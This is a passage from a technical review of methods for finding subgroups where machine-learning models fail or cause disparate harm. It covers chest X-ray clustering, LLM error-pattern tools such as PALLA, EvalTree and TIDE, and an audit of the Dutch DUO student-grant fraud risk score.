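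### Fifteen clusters and seventeen recorded groups

Bissoto and colleagues used 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a public dataset with more than 80 annotated factors, including patients' age, other illnesses and the direction of the X-ray beam. They trained a classifier on 80% of the images to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. On the 22,281 test images, its accuracy was 0.87 and its specificity was 0.94, but its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detected, was only 0.47.

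They grouped the images with a simplified version of Domino that combined a CLIP embedding of each image with the classifier's prediction. They left out the true diagnosis so that the method could also group new, undiagnosed patients. They fixed the number of clusters at 15, fitted the clusters on a separate set of 22,263 images, and assigned the test images to them. The 17 comparison groups each used one recorded attribute, such as "female", "over 60" or "edema" (fluid in the lungs).

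| | 15 clusters | 17 recorded groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Groups with significantly unusual accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with significantly unusual sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

The significance tests compared each group with all the other images and included a Bonferroni correction. The table omits specificity because two of the published figures for the recorded groups can't be right. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, but for patients with edema the study reports an accuracy of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.10.

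Some of the recorded groups were so large that their accuracy was bound to be close to the overall figure. Frontal images, for example, made up 18,894 of the 22,281 test images.

### What the clusters contained

Bissoto and colleagues described each cluster by looking for recorded attributes that were more common inside it than outside. The way the image was taken had the most influence on the clusters. Frontal views rarely shared a cluster with side views, and images with the beam entering from the front rarely shared one with images where it entered from the back. Edema was linked to seven clusters, and sex had a mild effect on five.

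Some clusters had no clear description. Two with similar profiles consisted largely of patients with support devices, such as tubes, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. Two clusters of side views differed by six percentage points in accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that experts should look at the images in such clusters for a cause missing from the records.

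The most useful discovery was probably a cluster called A10, where accuracy was 0.76. The researchers looked through its images and noticed many pacemakers. Only 200 of the test images had pacemaker labels, so an ordinary attribute search would have had almost no data to use. The model's AUC in this cluster was 0.87, about the same as overall, but its specificity was only 0.76. This suggests the model still ranked these patients well but put too many of them above its cut-off.

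The researchers then retrained the model to do better on A10. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the images with pacemaker labels. With so few images, an improvement of this size could be due to chance.

A test with artificial marks gives clearer evidence that clustering can find an unrecorded attribute. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays. Each mark had an 80% chance of being added if the heart was enlarged and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Without any information about the marks, the method produced separate clusters for images with neither mark, only the line, only the tag, and both. However, the marks were conspicuous and strongly linked to the diagnosis, so this was an easy case.

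### The cluster of positive predictions

Cluster A5 had the lowest accuracy in the study, 0.61. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, so the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in about 98% of the cluster's images, whether or not the patient had one. Bissoto and colleagues describe A5 simply as "positive preds".

A cluster like this can appear even if the model works equally well for every kind of patient. The overall figures imply that about 15% of the test patients had an enlarged heart and that the model gave a positive prediction for about 12%. Splitting the images by prediction alone would give about 58% accuracy on the positive predictions and 91% on the negative ones. Accuracy in the 15 clusters ranged from 61% to 92%.

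Bissoto and colleagues reply that accuracy depends on how common the disease is in a cluster, but that sensitivity and the AUC do not, and these also varied widely. But both measures depend on the model's predictions. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model predicts as positive, so it must be high in a cluster made up of positive predictions and low in a cluster with hardly any.

The AUC falls because patients with similar risks are harder to rank, as in the AFISP example. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the model's overall sensitivity and specificity. The AUC would then be 0.85 for all patients and about 0.68 for those with positive predictions. The AUC in A5 was 0.67, the only significantly unusual AUC in the study.

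Repeating the clustering with BiomedCLIP, an embedding trained on medical images and text, produced almost the same cluster. It again had an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.67, as expected if the cluster came from the predictions. BiomedCLIP also gave another low-accuracy cluster with many pacemakers, which makes the pacemaker finding more believable.

High predicted scores were also typical of A10 and of A9, a cluster of mostly women with support devices. These two clusters had the lowest accuracy after A5. In the remaining 12, accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than among the recorded groups. An attribute search could also have found the low accuracy of positive predictions, because the model's prediction is available for every case and can be added as a column.

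### The search that the study did not run

None of the 17 recorded groups combined two attributes. Searching for combinations would have been quick. The study used 20 attributes, and if each had two values, there would be 9,920 groups with up to three conditions. Some attributes had more than two values, but SliceLine handles far larger searches.

The model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in cluster A0, whose typical members were men with a high body mass index. Both attributes were in the records. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors assess patients with these characteristics themselves, but they don't report the model's sensitivity for all men with a high body mass index. Sensitivity was average for men (0.48) and for the most obese patients (0.47). The model may do much worse for patients with both attributes, or A0 may contain an unusual selection of such men because the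 clustering also used the model's predictions. A search over pairs of attributes would have shown which explanation is right.

The comparison shows that testing one attribute at a time misses a lot, and that clustering can draw attention to a feature that hardly anyone has labelled, such as a pacemaker. It doesn't measure how much of the problem lies outside the records.

### Creating the missing attributes

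Supporters of attribute searches can respond by creating the missing columns. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, distinguish methods that form groups and then describe them, such as Domino, from methods that describe every case and then form groups from the descriptions. Their method is of the second kind and writes the descriptions with a GPT model that can read images.

HiBug2 first builds a list of attributes. It prompts the GPT model to describe how pairs of images from the dataset differ, which can reveal properties that are rare or unevenly distributed. It also prompts the model to list what might make the task difficult, such as features that could make two similar kinds of animal hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image, so they can include a person's pose, the amount of clutter and the sharpness of the picture.

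The GPT model then lists possible values for each attribute, such as "sitting" and "lying down" for pose. It checks some of the images for values it missed, then assigns every image one value per attribute. "Not visible" is an option for attributes that may be absent. For 10,000 images, this takes about half an hour with 50 parallel requests.

Like SliceLine, HiBug2 builds longer combinations of attributes from shorter ones. It drops any group with fewer than ten images, along with every narrower version of that group. For combinations of four attributes, this search was about 510 times faster than checking every possibility. HiBug2 then removes groups where the model does better than in a broader version of the group, and ranks the rest by performance. The list of groups before this filtering doesn't depend on the deployed model, so checking a new model on the same images takes only a few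 seconds.

In a test on five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, HiBug2 found that the classifier ResNet18 did poorly at distinguishing polar bears from white teddy bears that weren't holding anything. Another model, BLIP, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photograph contained a man-made object, such as a zoo fence. Auditors are unlikely to prepare a column for man-made objects in advance, so this example supports the idea that generated attributes can go beyond what an auditor would think of.

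### Thousands of groups, fewer failures

HiBug2 returned 1,086 failing groups for ResNet18 on the bears and 11,357 for the smallest of four models that locate people's joints in photographs. These are far more groups than there are separate problems. HiBug2 counted a group as failing if the model's performance on it was at least 0.2 below average, and did not test for statistical significance. If ResNet18 had an accuracy of 0.78 for every kind of bear, a group of ten images would still count as failing about 5% of the time.

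The groups also overlap. Chen, Zhao and Xu retrained ResNet18 on 20 more images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.875 on such bears and from 0.840 to 0.862 on groups that shared one of the two conditions. On groups that shared neither condition, its accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.791.

A better test is whether the findings help with new images. The researchers used the worst groups to choose extra training data, then measured performance on a separate test set. They compared HiBug2 with HiBug, an earlier version that generates simpler attributes, and with choosing the same number of images at random.

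| Task and measure | Before | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying bears (accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Locating joints (average precision) | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians (average precision) | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 had the best average over five runs on all three tasks, so at least some of its groups reflect real weaknesses. Its advantage over HiBug was small, which suggests that using generated attributes at all matters more than HiBug2's improved way of generating them.

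HiBug2 can also predict failing groups that the available images don't cover. One method replaces a value in a known failing group with a similar value, and the other prompts the GPT model for suggestions. Performance in the predicted groups was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall, with the largest drop in object detection. This partly answers the objection that a search can only find what is in the data, although somebody still has to collect images to confirm each prediction.

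### When the generated attributes are wrong

When a model fills in a column, its mistakes can greatly change the average for a rare group. Chen, Zhao and Xu argue that a few wrong values won't change a group's average much, but this is true only for large groups. Suppose the 200 members of group Q from the earlier table share a property that nobody recorded, and a model labels all 10,000 cases for it. The model recognises 180 of the 200 but also wrongly labels 2% of the other cases, which adds 196, so more than half of the labelled group doesn't belong in it. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the deployed model's errors, the labelled group has an error rate of about 24% instead of Q's 40%.

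The labeling model's mistakes may also be related to the deployed model's errors. A blurred photograph can confuse both models. If the labeling model tends to label blurred animals as "lying down", the deployed model's failures will appear to concentrate on animals that are lying down, when the real cause is the blur. An auditor can detect this by having people check a random sample of labels, separately for correct predictions and errors. Chen, Zhao and Xu say they had few problems with the labels but give no measured accuracy.

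They also compare HiBug2 with Domino only by example. For a photograph of a van, Domino produced words such as "van" and "delivery", while HiBug2 also recorded that the background was cluttered and the van fully visible. This shows that HiBug2's descriptions are richer, but not that it finds more failures. Konforti and colleagues compared the two on known failures, but they gave HiBug2 the true concept labels, so their test doesn't show how well it works with generated labels.

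The bears, people and cars in these tests are all common in the training data of general-purpose models. Radiology is harder because the relevant differences may be subtle and the labelling model may not detect them. It is unclear whether generated attributes would have revealed the pacemakers in the X-ray study.

### Filters for a language model's mistakes

Attributes are easier to create for text, because a language model can read a question and describe what it requires. In some tasks, a program can also check each answer and report why it failed.

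*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes PALLA, a method that builds simple filters from the reasons a checker gives for rejecting a model's answers. The checker could be a compiler, for example, if the answers are program code. PALLA has the model produce a number of answers, runs the checker on them and groups the failures by reason. It then asks a larger language model to write short functions that recognise each kind of failure. It also tests each function on valid answers, and rejects those that would exclude too many of them. PALLA then repeats the process twice with the earlier filters switched on, to find mistakes that the first round missed.

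PALLA learned 20 filters for code that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, from rounds of 50 samples each. Together the filters caught 74.2% of the model's invalid answers, and the three most active caught 51.7%. One filter, which looked for three operations that don't exist in the form the model used, caught 35.0% by itself.

The errors were not always so concentrated. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the three most active filters caught between 0% and 75.5% of them. The 0% result came from Gemma3-12B writing TypeScript, where 95% of the answers were valid and there were only 25 failures to learn from. This shortage of failures is a serious limit for audits of good models, whose remaining failures may be rare but important.

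Filters for MLIR also worked poorly on other models. They caught 69.4% of the errors of the model they came from but only 24.4% of other models' errors. Filters for summaries that were supposed to leave out private data worked better on other models, catching 68.1% of their errors compared with 83.4% for the original model, because all the models tended to reveal names in similar ways.

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites other evidence that language models make the same few mistakes repeatedly. In one study of 14 models, two error types accounted for 86.35% of failures on a set of programming problems. But one of the two was AssertionError, which in such tests usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer, so a short list of error types can cover most failures without explaining them.

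PALLA's filters have a related limitation as audit tools. They check the model's answer, not the user's request, so they group failures by kind of mistake rather than by kind of case. A developer who knows that a model often invents operations still doesn't know which requests lead it to do so. A filter can stop a bad answer while the model is writing it, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of valid TypeScript programs from 16% to 70%. But it can't be used to warn users beforehand that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of task.

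### Grouping questions by skill

Clustering by topic or skill does describe the cases. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the skill that each test question requires, then embeds and clusters these descriptions. It repeatedly divides the clusters to form a tree that runs from broad skills to single questions. It does not use the deployed model's results to build the tree.

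EvalTree then works down from the top and tests whether accuracy in each cluster is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a cluster only if all of its sufficiently large subclusters are also below the threshold, which keeps it from reporting algebra in general when only one part of algebra is weak. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions correctly on counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% on geometry that required trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of clusters tested, so an auditor should check the reported weaknesses on new questions.

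The EvalTree results favour grouping questions without using the model's errors. The researchers compared EvalTree with TextDiff, which prompts a language model to identify what distinguishes a sample of questions the deployed model got wrong from a sample it got right. The deployed model was less accurate on new questions matching the weaknesses EvalTree reported than on those matching TextDiff's. EvalTree was also better at recovering ten weaknesses that the researchers had planted in each of two datasets by simulating a model's results.

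However, TextDiff is a weak representative of supervised methods. It uses only a sample of the errors to propose a list of weaknesses, and it doesn't search combinations or refine the groups. The planted weaknesses were also descriptions of skills, which are what EvalTree uses to form its clusters.

### Letting the results choose the split

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, provide a fairer test. Their method also builds a tree, but it uses the models' results to choose each split. At every step, a language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes ten ways of dividing the questions, for example by subject, number of steps or form of the answer. It sorts the questions under each proposal without seeing how any tested model did. TIDE then gives each proposal a score:

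[½ × (average fall in the variance of each model's results) + ½ × (rise in the variance between the models' averages)] × balance

The first part is high when questions in the same group tend to be all easy or all hard for a given model. The second is high when the groups reveal differences between models. Balance is the size of the smallest group divided by the average group size. With only one model, the second part disappears, and TIDE chooses among two-way splits as the regression tree on the loss does, except that it also accounts for balance.

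The balance sharply lowers the scores of rare groups. In the earlier example, splitting off P gave the regression tree an improvement of 9.0 and splitting off Q gave 18.4. Multiplying by the balance, which is 0.4 for P and 0.04 for Q, reduces these scores to 3.6 and 0.7, so TIDE would choose P. An auditor looking for small groups with severe problems would have to weaken this factor. But in Chen, Li and colleagues' tests, removing it made the ranking of weak groups much less stable on new questions.

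The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four sets of 3,000 questions. They built the trees on half of each set and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy in the weak groups was below overall accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | TIDE | EvalTree | TextDiff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 5.2 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
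| Reasoning (BBH) | 24.8 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 6.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 14.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

TIDE found weaker groups than EvalTree in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2 on academic questions, where EvalTree's groups were 12.1 points below average and TIDE's were only 1.4 points below. This result put EvalTree ahead overall on that dataset.

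These figures alone don't show that using the results made the difference, because TIDE can split the questions by many properties besides skill. In another experiment, the researchers chose at random among the same proposals, and the gap between the weak groups' accuracy and the overall accuracy fell from 13.6 points to 1.5. Finding groups this weak therefore required using the tested models' results to choose among the language model's descriptions.

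### Borrowing the errors of other models

An auditor can also form groups from the errors of models other than the deployed one. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) collected results from 18 models on 2,664 questions and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model got wrong. The method groups these questions mainly by which models fail on them, with a small weight on their meaning. A science question and a mathematics problem can end up in the same group if the same models fail on both.

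To test this, Saban left out one model at a time, formed the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of questions to rank the groups by how badly the left-out model did. With 50 questions spread over the groups, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions and 0.64 for questions spread evenly over the original datasets. With 100 questions, spreading them over the original datasets worked slightly better than spreading them over the groups.

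The missing model's errors don't influence the groups, so its error rates in them are free of the bias that comes from choosing groups by their errors. But this approach can miss a failure that no other model shares. The test also favoured FailureScope, because the task was to rank its own groups. Saban concludes that which models fail on a question is more informative than what the question says, but the experiment didn't include the obvious alternative of sampling from clusters based on meaning alone. For 12 models, 55.2% of the results were missing, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. Some questions may therefore have been grouped together because they came from datasets with the same gaps.

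### A test on the same images and texts

The test proposed earlier, which runs attribute searches and embedding methods on the same chest X-rays, could also show whether clustering detects failures that attribute searches can't. It would need a second attribute search that adds attributes generated by an image-reading model. Radiologists would check a random sample of the generated values, including enough of the deployed model's errors to show whether the two models make mistakes on the same images.

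Both attribute searches would also need a column with the deployed model's predictions. Otherwise, a cluster like A5 would count as a discovery even though a single column could have revealed it. To cover real failures as well as planted ones, radiologists would look through the worst clusters for a shared cause.

If the clusters still contained failures that neither search could find, and radiologists recognised what the patients had in common, this would be strong evidence for clustering. If adding the generated attributes closed the gap, the earlier attribute searches would have missed those failures because the data lacked the right columns, which auditors can increasingly create. The result might depend on how accurate the generated values are, so the researchers should repeat the search after correcting them.

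Most of what researchers need to compare these methods on language models already exists. They could give TIDE and EvalTree the same descriptions of each question and the same minimum group size. They could also plant some failures that depend on skill and others that depend on wording or length. People would need to check the descriptions, since TIDE uses the same language model to propose the groups and to decide which questions belong in them.

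## Harms without recorded outcomes or protected attributes

Most of the methods described so far look for errors, so they need the right answer for every case. But a decision can harm people without being an error. A model that selects people for fraud checks burdens everyone it selects. Selecting one ethnic group far more often than others can be unlawful, even when many of the checks find fraud.

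Auditors often lack two kinds of data they need to measure such a harm. They may not know the outcomes, because nobody checked most of the people for fraud, and they may not have the protected attribute, such as ethnicity, because privacy law restricts its collection. Holstege and colleagues argue that clustering can provide a starting point when the protected attribute is missing, and they tested this on a risk score for Dutch student grants.

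### The student-grant score

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some claim it while still living at home. To find them, the education agency DUO used a risk score from 2012 to 2023, which it calculated for more than 350,000 students. The score was a fixed rule and involved no machine learning:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + age correction)

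The education factor ranged from 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education to 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 120 for students of 18 or younger who shared a postcode with their parents to 5 for students of 25 or older who lived more than 50 km away. The correction added as many as 30 points for some students over 20. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. An 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120, while a university student of the same age who lived 30 km away scored 0.8 × 35 = 28. DUO staff then worked through the students in order of score and chose whom to check.

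In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about 376 students they had defended against DUO. The students included 367 with a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first report by a non-profit that DUO hired to investigate. DUO replied to the journalists that it did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them (DutchNews.nl, 2023). In March 2024, the education minister apologised in the lower house of the Dutch parliament for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

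The Dutch government set aside €61 million to refund about 10,000 students, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* describes a further €80 million scheme, which also offers €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty. The government accepts in a letter that some of the money will go to people who deliberately misused the grant, so compensation doesn't depend on whether DUO was right about a particular student.

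### How bias-aware clustering works

Holstege and colleagues used bias-aware hierarchical clustering, which Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya introduced in 2021 for recommendation systems. It needs a measure of harm for each person. Here the measure was 1 if the score rated a student as high risk and 0 otherwise, so the method was blind to ethnicity but not to the harm. The algorithm works as follows:

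1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, take the one in which the harm measure varies most.
3. Split it in two by similarity, using only the recorded attributes.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough and at least one has an average harm no lower than that of the original cluster.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every cluster has had its turn or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

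For a yes-or-no measure, the variation in step 2 is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of flagged students. It is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.17 when p is 3%, so the algorithm works first on clusters with a more even mix of flagged and unflagged students.

The condition on average harm in step 4 has no effect, because a cluster's average can't be higher than the averages of both its halves. The harm measure therefore determines only which cluster is split next. That order could affect the final clusters if the algorithm stopped early, but Holstege and colleagues let it run until any further split would have produced a cluster below the minimum size, so the order made no difference to them. The method was therefore ordinary clustering by similarity, except that the flag could still influence the clusters through the minimum size. The researchers chose that size from four values between 5,000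 and 30,000, using an index that is higher when clusters differ clearly.

The researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, correcting for the number of clusters. These precautions against chance findings matter less for a fixed rule, because students with the same education, age and distance receive the same score apart from the age correction.

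### The three clusters of 2014

The 2014 data covered 214,599 students with a known risk score. The table shows the three clusters. A non-European background means the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, usually far from their parents |
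| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students, on average closer to their parents |

The differences in the share of flagged students were almost the same in the holdout data. In 2019, when few university students still received the grant, the method found two clusters. The score flagged 17% of the students in the first cluster and 46% in the second. An estimated 14% of the students in the first cluster and 36% in the second had a non-European background.

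As Holstege and colleagues conclude, the clusters match the groups that the score was already known to disadvantage. But the score used only education, age and distance, apart from the age correction, and the clustering used the same three attributes. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands give only 160 combinations, which an auditor can put in a table without clustering.

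### What a plain table shows

The published rules give a score for each combination before the age correction. Counting the scores of 60 or more shows how strongly the flag depended on distance.

| Distance from parents | Combinations that reach the high-risk threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 2 km | 57 of 60 |
| 2 to 10 km | 22 of 40 |
| More than 10 km | 1 of 60 |

This count requires no data on any student. A supervised search with the flag as its target would also have been easy, because there are only 269 conjunctions to test (17 single conditions, 92 pairs and 160 triples). If the search could merge neighbouring distance bands, it would almost certainly have ranked "within 2 km" near the top.

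The clusters give a less accurate picture. Only half of the students in cluster 3 had a high-risk flag. By the published percentages, that cluster held only about two-fifths of all flagged students, and cluster 2 held more than half.

One reason is that the algorithm measured similarity by counting how many of the three attributes differed between a student and the centre of a cluster, treating every difference as equally large. A 19-year-old at a higher vocational level who lives 1.5 km from home scores 94. Moving the student 100 km away lowers the score to 22, while moving the student to higher professional education lowers it only to 85. Each move changes one attribute, so the clustering counts them equally, although only the first removes the flag.

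The result also depended on the settings. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes an earlier run on the same students with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. The worst cluster in that run contained 27,196 students, all at the higher vocational levels, and 53% of them were flagged. It therefore left out everyone at the two lowest levels, where 63% of grant recipients had a non-European background.

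Clustering could still have been useful as a routine warning, but a table or rule search could have given the same warning, and its results would have been easier to read. The score's criteria had been public since 2012, yet Algorithm Audit's first report found no evidence that parliament, journalists or lawyers had told DUO that the criteria might be biased. Regular reports of large differences between groups might have prompted someone to ask whether they were.

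### The link to migration background

The grant records didn't include migration background, so no method that used only those records could have revealed the link to it. The percentages in the cluster table come from Statistics Netherlands, which supplied counts by background for combinations of education, age and distance. Before that, investigators had relied on surnames and their own assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Without these counts, the clusters would have shown an auditor only that vocational students living near their parents had high scores. Someone familiar with Dutch education might have suspected a link to migration from that, but they could also have suspected it from the rules.

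Once the counts were available, simply comparing flagged students with the others showed the disparity almost as well as the clusters did. Among flagged students, 36% had a non-European background, compared with about 15% of the other students with a risk score. In cluster 3 the share was 41%, compared with 15% in the other two clusters. In the highest risk category, with scores of 80 or more, it was 43.5%.

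An auditor should also be careful about whom to exclude, because exclusions can change the measured disparity. DUO could not calculate a score for students whose parents' address it didn't know, and the clustering left these students out. In 2019 there were 11,260 of them, and 71% had a non-European background. Among students with a score, DUO's rule flagged about 48% of those with a non-European background and 34% of the others. If the students without a score count as unflagged, the difference nearly disappears, with 29% and 30% flagged.

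### The harm after the score

The score was only part of the process that harmed students. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 22% of grant recipients, 36% of those flagged and 63% of those staff selected for a check. Among flagged students, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select someone with a non-European background as someone of Dutch origin.

Clusters based on the flag can't show this second increase, but an auditor could have used selection for a check as the harm measure, because DUO recorded it. Algorithm Audit's first report did so with plain tables, before the data on background were available. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had an average score 3.7 times the overall average, but they were 8.3 times as likely as average to receive a home visit. The probable reason was that staff had instructions to look for students living near their parents,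 so distance counted against the same students twice.

### The outcomes that DUO recorded

Holstege and colleagues used the flag as their harm measure partly because only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data, about 1%, had a checked outcome. A search for false alarms would have had to exclude the rest.

These outcomes were also far from a random sample. According to the Addendum, DUO concluded that 1,240 of the 2,810 students it visited in 2014 had misused the grant. The published percentages imply that it reached this conclusion for about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the others. An auditor who treated these findings as correct could conclude that the visits were most accurate for the group that DUO discriminated against.

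That conclusion would be unsafe, because staff had chosen whom to visit and the evidence was sometimes very weak. Cursor reports that DUO lost a quarter of the court cases. The difference might reflect real misuse, the way staff selected students, or the way inspectors judged what they found, and the data can't separate these explanations. Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a visit that found no misuse, because they had so many more visits. Recorded outcomes can mislead an auditor when the process under audit helped produce them, as with the medical treatments discussed earlier.

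DUO also checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8%, or about 14 and 11 students. If misuse were equally common in all groups, about three of the 14 would have had a non-European background, far too few for a comparison. The samples showed a link between misuse and some distance bands, but no consistent link with education or age. These findings matter for the legal question of whether the criteria were justified, which can't be settled from the share of students flagged.

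### Searching for differences between two populations

When the protected attribute is available, an auditor can search directly for subgroups in which two populations fare differently. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) describes a supervised method for this called DiffSub. It compares two populations, such as men and women, within the same subgroup, whereas an ordinary search compares the subgroup with everyone. If 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a subgroup die, and the overall death rate is 20%, an ordinary search could miss the subgroup, but DiffSub would detect the 20-point difference between men and women.

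It looks for the subgroup that maximises

size^γ × difference − λ × dependence on other attributes

The size is the geometric mean of the shares of the two populations that fall in the subgroup. A subgroup with 40% of the men and 10% of the women has a size of √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and one with no women has a size of 0. The difference measures how far apart the two populations' outcome distributions are. The last term is a penalty that grows if the outcome still varies with age, income or other recorded attributes within the subgroup. Without this penalty, the two populations' outcomes might differ only because one population is older.

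DiffSub starts with soft conditions, so a person can partly satisfy "aged 40 to 60". It then gradually sharpens the conditions into a readable rule while adjusting their limits to improve the score. Numerical attributes therefore don't need to be cut into bands beforehand.

Xu and Vreeken tested DiffSub on simulated data with 2,000 cases and a planted subgroup in which the populations differed more than elsewhere. It recovered the subgroup most accurately in all three kinds of simulation. Ordinary subgroup discovery failed, as expected, because it isn't designed to find differences between populations.

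In data on COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, an ordinary search found patients under 74 without certain heart or brain conditions, who had low mortality regardless of sex. DiffSub found diabetic patients who weren't Black and had neither high blood pressure nor a history of disease in the brain's blood vessels. Men in this group died much more often than women, although the group's overall mortality wasn't high.

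The two populations can also be the predictions of two models. On the Adult income data, DiffSub compared the errors of a simple regression with those of a more flexible model. For people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, the simple model was wrong 20% of the time and the flexible one 3%. If this gap held on new cases, at least 17 percentage points of the simple model's error in this subgroup would be avoidable. The method is therefore useful for studying avoidable errors, as discussed under supervised clustering, even when no protected attribute is involved.

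The penalty matters when the aim is to estimate an effect. On a standard benchmark for treatment effects, DiffSub's error was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it. Two tree-based methods had errors of 2.17 and 2.33, and a method that produces no readable groups had the lowest error, 1.19. But DiffSub finds only one subgroup at a time, and Xu and Vreeken treat its results as hypotheses that need checking.

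The same penalty could hide the discrimination in DUO's score. Two students with the same education, age, distance and registration history received the same score, whatever their background. Xu and Vreeken prove that when a protected attribute affects an outcome only through recorded attributes, no subgroup can both show a difference between the populations and have zero dependence. A strong penalty would therefore steer DiffSub away from the kind of indirect disparity the minister apologised for, so an auditor would have to set λ close to zero.

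DiffSub is better suited to the manual selection, where staff could treat students with the same score differently. But it would need each student's background, or counts for each combination of background, selection and the other attributes. Statistics Netherlands broke down selection by background and risk category, but not also by education, age or distance.

### Which missing data stops each method

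| Method | Without checked outcomes | Without the protected attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute search or tree on the loss | Can't run | Finds groups with many errors, but can't compare protected groups |
| Attribute search or tree on the decision | Finds who is flagged, but not whether the flags are right | Finds who is flagged, but can't compare protected groups |
| Supervised clustering on the real outcome | Can't run | Forms groups, but can't compare protected groups |
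| Clustering by similarity | Forms groups, but can't rank them by error | Forms groups, but can't compare protected groups |
| Bias-aware clustering on the decision | Finds clusters with many flags, but not whether the flags are right | Finds clusters with many flags, but can't compare protected groups |
| Differential subgroup discovery | Can compare decisions, but not errors | Can't compare protected groups at all |

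A missing protected attribute does not favor clustering, because a rule search that targets the model's decisions can also run without it. Neither method can show, without that attribute, that a group with many flags contains mostly people of one background.

An auditor can sometimes fill this gap without seeing anyone's ethnicity. The auditor could send a list of suspicious subgroups to an office such as Statistics Netherlands and receive only the share of people from each background in each subgroup. Statistics Netherlands rounded its counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The EU's AI Act may also allow more direct access. It contains a possible exception for sensitive data that are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say its relation to existing privacy law remains uncertain.

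Missing outcomes are harder to replace because somebody has to check people at random. DUO would need to check about 750 students from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%. That is fewer visits than it made in 2014, but most of the students visited would have done nothing wrong.

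## Whether people can understand and use the groups found

A method outputs only a list of groups, and people can draw the wrong conclusion from it even when the auditor has all the data the method needs. A rule can describe its group exactly and still suggest the wrong cause. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model fails in snow may spend months collecting winter photographs that don't help.

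### Fifteen people and sixty slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without deliberately introducing any failures. For five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli, they produced 20 slices with Domino, 20 with PlaneSpot and, for comparison, 20 random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

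The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. A slice appeared as 20 photographs, with red borders around the model's errors. The participants described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

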